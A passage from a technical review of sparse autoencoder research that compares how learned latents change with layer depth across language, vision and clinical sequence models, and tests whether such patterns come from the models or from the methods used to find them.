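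The probing tasks wouldn't reveal an output stage, because they all concern words already in the text and none measures an effect on the model's predictions. Tenney and colleagues saw scores drop in the last one or two layers for some tasks, but they attribute this to overfitting, as a new layer can add features that interfere with the probe. Deng, Tao and Benton found sparser activations near the output of small BERT models, which is better evidence than this drop that masked models also narrow their representations at the end.

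BERT is therefore relevant only to the first two of the three predictions about thirds of the network. A direct test of the third would need a masked model and a next-token model of the same size, trained on the same text, with a sparse autoencoder at every layer of both. If late output features come from the training objective, the logit lens should link late latents to the masked word in the masked model and to the next word in the next-token model.

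## Vision transformers, CLIP and clinical records

BERT and GPT-2 are both trained on text, but with different objectives. Two other kinds of model help separate the effect of the input from that of the training objective. Image encoders take no text as input and do not predict a next token. A small model of medical records also takes no sentences as input, but it does predict the next item in a sequence.

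### Patches and the class token

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and uses one learned matrix to turn the pixels of each patch into a vector. With patches 32 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 49 vectors. The layers work much as they do in a language model, except that each patch can attend to all the others, not just earlier ones.

Unlike text tokens, image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary. Two patches are almost never identical, so no latent can be specific to one patch the way a latent can be specific to the token "bank". The nearest equivalent is a latent that depends only on properties of the patch's own pixels, such as their colour.

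The model also adds a class token, an extra position that summarises the image. Its vector starts out the same for every image and gains information about the image only by attending to the patches.

OpenAI's CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that their output vectors are similar for an image and its caption and dissimilar for mismatched pairs. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with texts such as "A photo of a tabby cat" and choosing the class with the highest cosine similarity (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*). The image's output vector comes from the final class token alone, so the patch vectors that leave the last layer don't affect the result. The image encoder has no unembedding matrix and nothing that corresponds to a next token, whereas in GPT-2 the last vector at every position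 yields a prediction.

The prediction that late latents raise or lower the probability of particular next tokens has no direct counterpart here, but Joseph and colleagues measured something close to it. They compared each image with 5,000 words and turned the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. They then set one latent to a very high value at every position. If $P_{i,v}$ and $\tilde{P}_{i,v}$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for image $i$ before and after the change, the latent's steerability over $N$ images is

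$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_v \left(\tilde{P}_{i,v} - P_{i,v}\right)^2 .$$

A latent scores about 1 if it moves all the probability onto one previously unlikely word, and about 0.1 if it spreads the probability evenly over ten such words. In a sample of 12,000 latents from the last layer, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100 put nearly all the probability on a single word. Late latents in CLIP can therefore have specific effects on the output, but the words describe the image rather than what comes next.

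### From shapes to objects

In image models, a single latent can represent a feature as simple as a curve. Joseph and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Liv Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an older image model that isn't a transformer.

There is less evidence on how such features change with depth in CLIP. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) mainly studied layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP encoder, but they also trained dictionaries at layers 2, 5 and 8 with the same settings. On a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the three strongest latents at layers 5 and 8 responded to a triangular shape, and those at layer 11 responded to the bridge itself. The strongest latents at layer 2 were harder to interpret. This progression from a simple shape to a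 particular object resembles the one in language models, but it comes from a single photograph rather than from counts.

The same paper adapts the entropy measure to images by replacing tokens with the class labels of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog. High entropy means almost the opposite here. A latent for the colour blue has high entropy because it activates on many classes, although blue is a simple visual property, while a latent for one breed of dog has low entropy. If image features become more abstract with depth, label entropy could therefore fall where token entropy would rise.

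In experiments by Joseph and colleagues, the best layer for removing latents from CLIP depended on the task. They tried to stop CLIP from relying on hair colour when it classified celebrities by gender, and on land or water backgrounds when it classified birds. At each layer, they removed the latents that were more active when the misleading attribute was present. Accuracy on the group CLIP classified worst improved most at layers 7 and 8 for hair colour, from 77.8% to 81.1%, and at layer 2 for backgrounds, from 22.4% to 24.6%. A looser rule for selecting latents gave larger gains, which peaked at layer 9 for hair colour and layer 5 for backgrounds.

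Joseph and colleagues suggest that features spread over an image are easier to separate in early layers, before they mix with others, while local features such as blond hair are easier to separate in later layers. The order was the same under both rules, but two tasks are little evidence for a general trend. The background result also doesn't mean that early layers represent whole scenes, because a latent for blue, rippled texture might be enough to detect water.

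Labels based on strongly activating images can also be wrong. Two latents may activate on nearly the same images and regions while one represents a colour and the other a texture. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels in two recent image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, but did not compare layer depths. A language model read a description based on the images that activated a latent most, then predicted which of two new images would activate that latent more. It was right for 59% to 63% of pairs of bird photographs and 71% to 74% of pairs from ImageNet, where chance is 50%.

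The team then replaced the description with the images, added images with low activation, and included reconstructions showing how a picture changed when they raised or lowered the latent. Accuracy on birds rose to between 69% and 75%. So a label such as "texture" for an early latent is uncertain if it depends only on a description of the images that activate the latent most strongly.

### Different profiles at different positions

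*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source software library, provides dictionaries for the residual stream at all 12 layers of CLIP-B/32, numbered from 0. Each dictionary has 49,152 latents. Some dictionaries learned from both the patches and the class token, and others from only one of these.

The first two data columns below come from dictionaries trained on both the class token and patches. The next two come from TopK dictionaries with $K = 64$ trained on the class token, and the last comes from ReLU dictionaries trained on patches.

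| Layer | L0, all positions | L0, class token | Variance unexplained, class token | Dead latents, class token | Dead latents, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 40 | 10% | 53% | 0% |
| 1 | 1,508 | 27 | 4% | 95% | 55% |
| 2 | 718 | 10 | 4% | 94% | 2% |
| 3 | 2,054 | 78 | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| 4 | 2,068 | 157 | 6% | 93% | 0% |
| 5 | 1,954 | 229 | 7% | 78% | 0% |
| 6 | 1,718 | 321 | 8% | 71% | 0% |
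| 7 | 1,688 | 494 | 10% | 34% | 0% |
| 8 | 1,571 | 791 | 13% | 6% | 8% |
| 9 | 1,534 | 1,053 | 15% | 1% | 15% |
| 10 | 1,293 | 1,010 | 14% | 5% | 0% |
| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 | 16% | 2% | 44% |

Patches make up 49 of the 50 positions, so the first column mostly describes them. Their L0 rises to a peak at layer 4 and then declines, except for a dip at layer 2, where the penalty was five times as strong. The class token's L0 rises from 40 to 1,189. Each layer's two figures come from the same dictionary, so differences in training can't explain why the patches and the class token have different profiles.

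As in GPT-2 small, growing vector length could explain part of the class token's rise under a fixed penalty. But unexplained variance also rises, from 4% to 16%, in the TopK dictionaries, which have no such penalty. The class token therefore becomes harder to represent with a fixed number of latents, which makes sense if it starts with almost nothing specific to the image and gradually gains information from the patches.

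The decline for patches also appears in the 2024 study by Lim and colleagues, whose CLIP model uses smaller patches. With a fixed penalty, L0 was 243, 299, 182 and 149 at layers 2, 5, 8 and 11. They count layers from 1, so their peak is at the same depth as the table's. Dividing the L1 penalty figures by L0 gives an average strength per active latent of about 0.04 at layer 2 and 0.19 at layer 11. Stronger activations should lift more latents above zero, so the fixed penalty probably didn't cause the fall in L0.

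Dead latents are less reliable evidence. In the class-token dictionaries, over 90% of latents are dead at layers 1 to 4, and almost none are dead near the output. This would follow from Simon and colleagues' explanation of dead latents if the class token barely varies between images in the early layers. In patches, Joseph and colleagues see the share of dead latents rise with depth, and they suggest that information moves from the patches to the class token.

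However, the patch dictionary for layer 1 has the most dead latents. The sparsity penalties also range from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$, and layer 10, which has the strongest penalty, has no dead latents. The dictionaries trained on patches and the class token together have practically no dead latents at any layer.

Gu and colleagues show how class-token latents draw on the patches. They trained one dictionary on patches in the second-to-last layer and another on the class token in the last. If $z_{p,k}$ is the activation of patch latent $k$ at patch $p$, $w_k$ its decoder direction and $g_p$ the gradient of a class-token latent with respect to that patch's vector, the patch latent's contribution is

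$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \left| z_{p,k}\,(g_p \cdot w_k) \right| .$$

The sum covers only the patches with the largest gradients. For example, a stripe latent with an activation of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.5 at one patch adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the sum. Shifting the patches along a combination of the highest-scoring directions consistently changed the class-token latent. One class-token latent can therefore depend on several simpler patch latents with different activation patterns.

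### When a reconstruction improves the output

In GPT-2 small, replacing the activations with a reconstruction did the most damage at layer 11. In CLIP, replacing them at layer 11 with the reconstruction from the TopK class-token dictionary slightly lowers the classification loss, from 6.7622 to 6.7578, even though this layer has the most unexplained variance. Setting the layer's output to zero raises the loss only to 6.9086, about the value for guessing evenly among 1,000 classes, so the improvement is 3% of the difference between the original loss and the loss with zeroed output.

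Lim and colleagues' 2024 figures show the same trend. Their reconstructions lowered CLIP's contrastive loss by 0.077 at layer 11 and 0.029 at layer 8, and left it unchanged at layer 5. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries remove noise. Both teams trained their dictionaries on ImageNet, so these may also discard variation that doesn't help with that kind of photograph.

The improvement doesn't always occur at late layers. At layer 11 of the same model, a ReLU class-token dictionary left 35% of the variance unexplained, and its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.023.

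### Object categories in DINOv2

CLIP's captions could encourage the encoder to represent objects and scenes that people name. DINOv2, which learns from images without captions or labels, provides a useful comparison. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary and a linear probe on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers. In the early layers, the dictionaries reconstructed the vectors very accurately with few active latents, but the probes couldn't identify the object. With depth, the probes improved, while reconstruction error and the number of active latents (L0) rose.

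Low error in an early layer isn't evidence that the dictionary has found good features, because there is little to reconstruct. It also doesn't show that the early layers lack information about objects, since the study didn't cover the patches.

To measure abstraction, the team used WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts that contains all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each latent, they found the set $C$ of classes that activate it and the smallest branch $h$ that contains them all. If $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes on that branch, then

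$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}.$$

One latent at layer 24 activates on seven bird species and has a coverage of 0.119, which implies that the branch for birds has 59 classes. A latent that activated on all 59 and nothing else would have a coverage of 1. Latents for a single class also have a coverage of 1, so the measure is informative only for latents that activate on several classes.

Most latents at layer 24 responded either to one class or to many unrelated ones. High coverage became more common at layers 28, 32 and 36. At layer 36, 90 latents completely covered a group of several classes, such as woodwind instruments, warships, or sharks and rays. Another of these groups, whales, has only two ImageNet classes, so it is easier to cover fully than birds. One sentence in the paper's discussion states that early layers match the hierarchy more strongly, which contradicts these results.

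In a longer paper, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared all 40 dictionaries with two baselines, random directions and the entries of the original vectors. Coverage exceeded 0.99 for 479 of the dictionaries' 491,520 latents, 6 of 491,520 random directions, and none of the 61,440 vector entries. The dictionaries find categories that the baselines miss, but only about one latent in a thousand reaches this coverage.

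### A model of clinical records

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studied FlatASCEND, a transformer with eight layers and 14.5 million parameters. The model processes a patient's record as a sequence of coded events. One token may represent a high blood sugar result, and another a prescription for metformin. The model learns to predict the next event and the time until it happens.

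The team trained dictionaries at ten points, from the input (layer 0) to the output of the final normalization (layer 9), for both outpatient records from the INSPECT dataset and intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV. Each dictionary has 3,072 latents and allows 16 to be active. For INSPECT, which has 220 token types, they also measured how many types activate each latent at two layers.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
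|---|---|---|
| Latents that activate on one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per latent | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Latents confined to one clinical category | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Entropy over clinical categories (nats) | 0.06 | 0.43 |

At layer 6, 92.2% of latents still had more than half of their activations in a single broad category, such as laboratory tests, medication or diagnoses, so most had not become arbitrary mixtures. One latent from the MIMIC-IV dictionary activates on benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, the drugs used to sedate patients on ventilators. Another is 84% specific to warfarin, a blood thinner, so some latents at this depth still respond mainly to one token.

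A latent that activates on 30 token types could represent a clinical concept or several unrelated things. Because only two layers were measured, it is also unclear whether latents are broadest in the middle layers or keep getting broader with depth.

Explained variance, which is available for every layer, falls on INSPECT from 100% at the input to a low of 84.8% at layer 6, then rises slightly to 86.0% at layer 9. On MIMIC-IV it falls at every step, from 100% to 88.4%, although Sainsbury and colleagues describe a U-shaped curve in both datasets. The choice of $K$ affects explained variance more than depth does among the later layers. At layer 6 on INSPECT, explained variance is 67.1% with $K = 8$ and 93.9% with $K = 32$.

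The latents depend on the random starting point of training. Across three runs on INSPECT, 42.3% of latents at layer 0 had a close match in every run, compared with 21.0% at layer 6 and 19.8% at layer 9. The researchers therefore treat individual latents as illustrations rather than stable medical markers.

They also tested whether the layer 6 latents help to predict deaths. With complete INSPECT records, a classifier based on the latents reached an AUC of 0.929, compared with 0.811 for one based on the original activations. But complete records can include events just before death that reveal the outcome. When the classifiers saw only the first year of each record and predicted death within three years, the latents did worse than the activations, with an AUC of 0.697 compared with 0.800. With the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV records, the latents reached 0.836, lower than the 0.864 from a simple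 count of events. Their dictionaries therefore lose information that matters for prediction.

An intervention on latents for slow blood clotting was also inconclusive. The team removed these latents and checked whether the records FlatASCEND generated still showed warfarin's effect on clotting. To avoid adding reconstruction error, they changed the activation $h$ only by the difference between the edited latents $z'$ and the original ones $z$:

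$$h' = h + W_{dec}(z' - z).$$

This reduced the noise 86-fold, but in none of the four experiments was the effect outside the range produced by removing random latents.

### What follows the input and what follows the objective

In all these models, the first vectors at positions that carry input contain little besides that input, whether a word, a patch or a blood test. Early latents should therefore be tied to simple properties of the input under any training objective. The architecture doesn't guarantee that later latents become broader, so the broader later latents in DINOv2 and FlatASCEND are better evidence that the trend extends beyond language.

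The position of the most abstract latents seems to depend on the training objective. In language models, the overlap between translations peaks in the middle layers and falls towards the output, where the model has to predict a token. CLIP instead has to produce a vector that matches a description of the whole image, which doesn't require turning objects back into patches. In the Golden Gate Bridge example, the latents for the bridge itself are in CLIP's second-to-last layer. In DINOv2, category latents are still becoming more common at layer 36 of 40.

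FlatASCEND predicts the next token and uses tied embeddings, so it should have an output stage like a language model's. But Sainsbury and colleagues didn't measure which events its late latents promote. Explained variance recovers by only 1.2 percentage points on INSPECT, which is too little to establish such a stage, especially since it doesn't recover on MIMIC-IV.

The training objective can't account for every difference between image encoders either. DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, also learns without captions. In the *Prisma* dictionaries for DINO, the class token activates 959 latents at layer 1, more than the average of 549 across all positions, whereas in CLIP it activates 27. A sparse class token in the early layers is therefore not common to all vision transformers. The high L0 in DINO doesn't prove that the class token already describes the image, because the same 959 latents could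 be active for every image.

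## Whether the division belongs to the model or to the method

The measured mix of latent types at each depth depends on the model, but also on the dictionaries and on how researchers score or label the latents and count them. To separate these influences, researchers have trained dictionaries on networks with random weights, fixed parts of a dictionary at random values, repeated the training from different starting points, and studied depth without dictionaries.

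### How a method could produce the pattern

The logit lens ignores the layers between a latent and the output, which can make late latents look special. Suppose latents at every depth end up promoting "war" equally, but each layer between a latent and the output reduces the match between its decoder direction and the unembedding row for "war" to 90% of its previous value. The match would be 59% of its full value five layers from the output and 12% twenty layers from it. With a cut-off of 50%, the lens would find latents for "war" only near the output. In models with tied embeddings, such as Gemma 2, latents for input tokens in the first layers also score highly. Scores can therefore be high at both ends and low in between because directions in the middle don't resemble any token's embedding.

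Written labels can make latents sound more abstract than they are. A latent labelled "harmful requests", for example, may activate on only some harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the latent. In preliminary tests, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, probably because such descriptions are sometimes too general. Of the latents they tested in a dictionary of a million for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 had interpretability scores of at least 0.9, but 82 of these activated on at most half of the new passages.

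If the explainer doesn't know which layer a latent comes from, this habit inflates the number of abstract latents without necessarily creating a trend across layers. A person or model that knows the layer and expects later layers to be more abstract could create such a trend, for example by interpreting a latent for "tasks" as a word at layer 2 and as a concept at layer 20.

Using the same width and sparsity at every depth can also distort the counts. Sainsbury and colleagues acknowledge this for their clinical model when they say layer 6 has the most distributed representations "under this SAE dictionary". Even a dictionary whose width and sparsity match the data can miss most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with 20 active on average, and trained dictionaries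 with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of dictionary explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features. The other three types, including JumpReLU, recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

A small change in frequency could then look like a change of stage. Suppose two layers each represent 5,000 token features and 5,000 concept features, and each layer's dictionary finds only the 5,000 most common. If every token feature is slightly more common than every concept feature at the first layer, and slightly less common at the second, the first dictionary will contain only token features and the second only concept features.

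Cut-offs can also move a peak. Say 30% of latents at layer 8 score above 0.5 on some measure and 5% score above 0.9, while at layer 20 the figures are 20% and 10%. This type of latent peaks at layer 8 with the lower cut-off and at layer 20 with the higher one. A researcher who chooses the cut-off after seeing both curves can pick the one that fits the expected order. This objection applies less to Liu and Deng's curves for coherent token lists, because their shape hardly changes with the cut-offs.

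### Networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model.

| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings | Token entropy of the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned | rises with depth |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | learned | low, no similar rise |
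| Re-randomized throughout | random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | random | low, no similar rise |
| Step 0 | the model's own weights before training | the same | low, no similar rise |
| Control | learned | new random noise at each occurrence of a token | high throughout |

All the main dictionaries used TopK with 32 active latents and had 64 times as many latents as the stream has entries. The team trained one at every layer of the smallest models, at every second layer of Pythia 1B and at every fourth layer of Pythia 6.9B.

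To score interpretability, they drew 100 latents from each dictionary and had Llama 3.1 70B describe each one from the passages that activate it. The same model was then given the description and passages with some tokens marked, and judged whether the marked tokens activate the latent. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In Pythia 70M, the random networks scored worse relative to the trained ones, so the score distinguished trained from random networks better in small models than in large ones.

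Reconstruction gave similar results. Error tended to fall with depth in the trained and random networks, and tended to rise only in the control. The re-randomized networks resembled the trained ones more closely than the step 0 networks did, possibly because re-randomizing keeps the size of the learned weights. Reconstruction error can therefore change clearly with depth even without training.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve a sparse structure already present in the text. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and $z$ says which few of them are active. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

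$$Wx = (WD)z .$$

The directions are different, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. If "bank" had its own direction before the multiplication, it will generally have one afterwards, and a dictionary can find it. This works even if the embeddings are random, as long as "bank" has the same vector each time. The control removes that consistency. In small artificial tests, the team also found that the output of a random feed-forward network was easier to represent sparsely than its input, so random layers may add sparse structure as well as preserve it.

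The descriptions of latents from random networks show how misleading labels can be. At layer 24 of a re-randomized Pythia 6.9B, one latent activates on "tasks" in all three of its strongest examples, but the explainer described it as nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs, often in a professional context. At layer 20 of another version, a latent responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label refers to people or entities with authority over something. These networks have learned nothing about work or authority, so the abstraction comes from the explainer.

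Token entropy rose with depth only in the trained networks, where some latents also had both high entropy and high interpretability scores, meaning that they activated on many different tokens and their descriptions predicted those activations. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. The control had high entropy but low scores, so high entropy is convincing only when the description also predicts the latent's activations.

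The team repeated parts of the experiment with ten times as much training text, with different widths and sparsity levels, and with five random seeds for Pythia 70M. In one of these checks, they trained the dictionaries for Pythia 1B on a million tokens instead of a billion. Interpretability scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers but declined sharply with depth. If one suite has less training than another, its late latents may look harder to interpret for that reason alone.

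These results weaken three kinds of evidence about depth. Interpretability scores and reconstruction curves can look much the same in a random network as in a trained one. Lists of single-token latents from early layers are also weak evidence that those layers specialise, because the random networks had such latents at layers 12 to 28 of 32. A dictionary seems to find single-token latents by default. Training adds a growing proportion of latents that depend on something else, and the rising entropy supports that part of the claim.

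However, entropy can't distinguish the middle of the network from the end. A latent for legal disputes activates on many different tokens, and so does one that promotes verbs ending in "-ing" after "without", "by" or "was". The falling overlap between translations near the output is better evidence of a separate late stage. A random network should have no way to represent "small" and the French "petit" similarly, so translations should overlap little more than unrelated texts do at any depth, apart from shared names and numbers. Running the translation test on a re-randomized model would check this.

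### Random parts in the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues kept the models intact and randomized the dictionaries. One baseline froze the decoder directions at their random initial values, and another froze the encoder at its random initial values. A third, called soft-frozen, let the decoder learn but required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

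On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionaries had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. (BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens.) The soft-frozen dictionaries also did about as well when the researchers used latents to edit facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures aren't enough to show that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

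But "soft-frozen" is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start $r$ can be

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. If $u$ is a real feature of the model, the latent's cosine similarity to it is 0.6. For two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional stream, it would typically be about 0.02. The stricter baselines did worse. JumpReLU dictionaries explained 85% of the variance when fully trained and 79% when soft-frozen, but only 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. With BatchTopK, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to between 0.57 and 0.62 when the decoder was frozen. Learned directions therefore do matter, though less than the usual scores suggest.

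A dictionary with a frozen decoder matched a fully trained one on one test, which used the single latent that best predicted a concept, such as the topic of a news article. Both dictionaries reached an accuracy of 0.70 at an L0 of 225. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Searching each layer for the best latent for a concept is therefore likely to find a reasonable one at every depth, so finding one at a particular layer is not evidence that the layer specialises in that concept.

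These experiments covered two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, so they don't test the depth pattern. Counting latent types in frozen-decoder dictionaries at every layer would test it. If the usual curve still appeared, it would have to come mainly from the activations, since the decoder directions would be random at every depth. Otherwise, the curve would depend on what the dictionary learns.

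### Different starting points

Even fully trained dictionaries for the same layer differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They matched the latents in each pair one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

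Two dictionaries with 131,000 latents each, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two with 32,768 latents each, trained on the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents or more active latents reduced it. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK dictionaries, even at similar sparsity. Unmatched latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in the other dictionary responds to characters inside longer words. A later paper, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), has the subtitle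 *Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility*.

Reproducibility varies with depth. In one study, overlap was almost constant across the middle layers and lower in the earlier layers and the last one. But in Sainsbury and colleagues' clinical model, latents at the input were about twice as reproducible as those at layers 6 and 9. The two studies used different kinds of data and activations, so it is unclear which pattern is typical.

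The share of each type could still be stable even if individual latents aren't, just as two opinion polls can interview different people and get nearly the same result. If 30% of the latents a dictionary could learn were token latents, and training drew 32,768 of them at random, the share would typically vary by about 0.25 percentage points between runs. Examining 100 latents per layer, as Heap and colleagues did for their interpretability scores, would add about 4.6 points of noise.

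The comparison with polls holds only if every type is equally likely to recur, which may not be true. Paulo and Belrose found that latents that activate very rarely were the least likely to have a match in other runs. If concept latents activate less often than token latents, their number could vary more between runs.

Paulo and Belrose measured whether individual latents recur, but not whether types of latent do. The two runs on the Othello model are a small test of whether types recur. In both runs, latents for stable pieces were most common in layers 2 to 4, but the counts at layer 1 differed by more than a factor of two. The shape of a curve may therefore be more reproducible than its height, provided every layer's dictionary has the same design. Changing the design can substantially change each type's share, as the lookup table for tokens and the averaging over chunks of text both did.

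Seeds also affect how to interpret matches between layers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose say that Balagansky and colleagues' success at matching latents between layers of Gemma 2 may depend on this. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions stay near their starting points even after the loss has levelled off, so two latents in neighbouring layers could point in similar directions partly because they started from the same one. The same doubt applies to Laptev and colleagues' matches between residual stream dictionaries. Repeating both studies with a different seed for each layer would show how much of the continuity comes from the model.

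### Removing and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues looked for stages without using dictionaries. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they deleted one layer at a time or swapped it with its neighbour, without further training. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy. Most of the damage came from changes to the first and last layers, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

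The residual stream makes this easier to understand. If layers $a$ and $b$ run in their normal order, the result is $x + a(x) + b(x + a(x))$. After a swap, it is $x + b(x) + a(x + b(x))$. When each layer changes the stream only slightly, both are close to

$$x + a(x) + b(x).$$

A swap does serious damage only if layer $b$ depends on something that layer $a$ has just written. The middle layers' robustness to swaps is therefore evidence that neighbouring layers work largely independently, but not that they work on abstract features.

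The division may also have little to do with language. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites evidence that residual networks that classify images also tolerate the deletion of layers, although the first layer is again exceptionally important. Image networks without residual connections don't share this tolerance. In the paper's own test on a transformer, only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other, including the last, hardly raised perplexity. Deletion experiments thus consistently support a distinct beginning, but their evidence for a distinct end is mixed.

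Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements in 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, and proposed four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence | Approximate position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | joins nearby tokens into words and names | attention concentrates on the preceding few tokens | first few layers |
| Feature engineering | builds features for meaning | probes for word meaning become more accurate | up to about the midpoint |
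| Prediction ensembling | turns these features into candidate next tokens | prediction neurons appear, and logit-lens predictions become more certain | from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | removes features that are no longer useful | suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons | last few layers |

The evidence for feature engineering is weaker than the table may suggest. The probes classified whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Their accuracy peaked in the middle of the network, but at only around 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The low accuracy could mean that the models represent word senses poorly or that a linear probe is the wrong tool for comparing them.

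The evidence for the two later stages doesn't depend on dictionaries, but it depends partly on the logit lens. Lad and colleagues used the lens to measure how certain the model is at each layer, and the definitions of prediction and suppression neurons also rely on it. If the lens favours late layers, this evidence has the same bias as the output scores for latents. Neurons of either type are also a minority in every layer, at most about 3% in the GPT-2 models, 10% in Pythia and a quarter in Phi.

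Another experiment measured the model's actual output instead of using the lens. The team ran each layer in a block of five twice, in the order 5-5-6-6-7-7 and so on. Repeating layers in the second half of the network made the final predictions more certain than the unmodified model's. Repeating layers at about 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark results. This is good evidence that late layers sharpen predictions, though they could do so by either suppressing unlikely tokens or promoting the most likely one.

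Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis and accept that individual tokens may follow different paths. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), calls the last stage "residual calibration", which fits the finding that some late neurons make overconfident predictions less certain instead of sharpening them.

### Boundaries in five model families

The table converts each study's boundaries to relative depth, where it gives any. Most figures are approximate.

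| Family | Models | What the study measured | Where it found a change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | small | separation of word senses by latents | rises from about 50%, with no later fall | Minegishi and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | medium | prediction and suppression neurons | 50% and the very end | Gurnee and colleagues |
| Pythia | 70M to 6.9B | token entropy of latents | rises with depth, no boundary proposed | Heap and colleagues |
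| Pythia | 12B | similarity of whole activation vectors | 8% and 97% | Sawmya and colleagues |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | input and output scores of latents | 50% and 66% | Arad and colleagues |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 2B | subspaces of dense latents | between 15% and 38%, then after 85% | Sun and colleagues |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 2B | origin of residual stream latents | 23% and 62% | Laptev and colleagues |
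| Llama | Llama-3.1-8B | tokens that latents detect or promote, from weights | curves cross at 34% | Liu and Deng |
| Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | how evenly latents respond to five languages | highest in the middle | Harrasse and colleagues |
| Llama, Qwen | Llama 3.2 1B, 3B; Qwen 2.5 0.5B to 3B | prediction neurons and probes for word meaning | about 50%, then the last few layers | Lad and colleagues |

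The order of the stages is more consistent across model families than the stage boundaries are. Features tied to the current token weaken first, and features tied to the next token strengthen later, but no single pair of boundaries fits all the studies, even within one family. Much of the disagreement must come from what the researchers measured, since three of the Gemma rows cover the same model and use the same suite of dictionaries.

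The output stage appears to start about halfway through the layers when judged by neurons, and about two thirds of the way through when judged by latents in Gemma 2. Both estimates could be right, because a neuron shows what a layer adds, while a residual stream latent shows what has accumulated by that point. New contributions could begin to favour particular next tokens several layers before they outweigh what the stream already contains. Comparing neurons and latents in a single model would test this explanation, but neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Lad and colleagues included Gemma.

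### Two divisions of Gemma 2 2B

Gemma 2 2B allows a closer comparison because Arad and colleagues' scores and Sun and colleagues' subspaces both cover all 26 layers.

| Layers | Input and output scores | Subspace of dense latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | input scores high | early cluster |
| 5–9 | input scores high | between clusters |
| 10–12 | input scores high | middle cluster |
| 13–17 | both low | middle cluster |
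| 18–22 | output scores high | middle cluster |
| 23–25 | output scores high | differs from both clusters |

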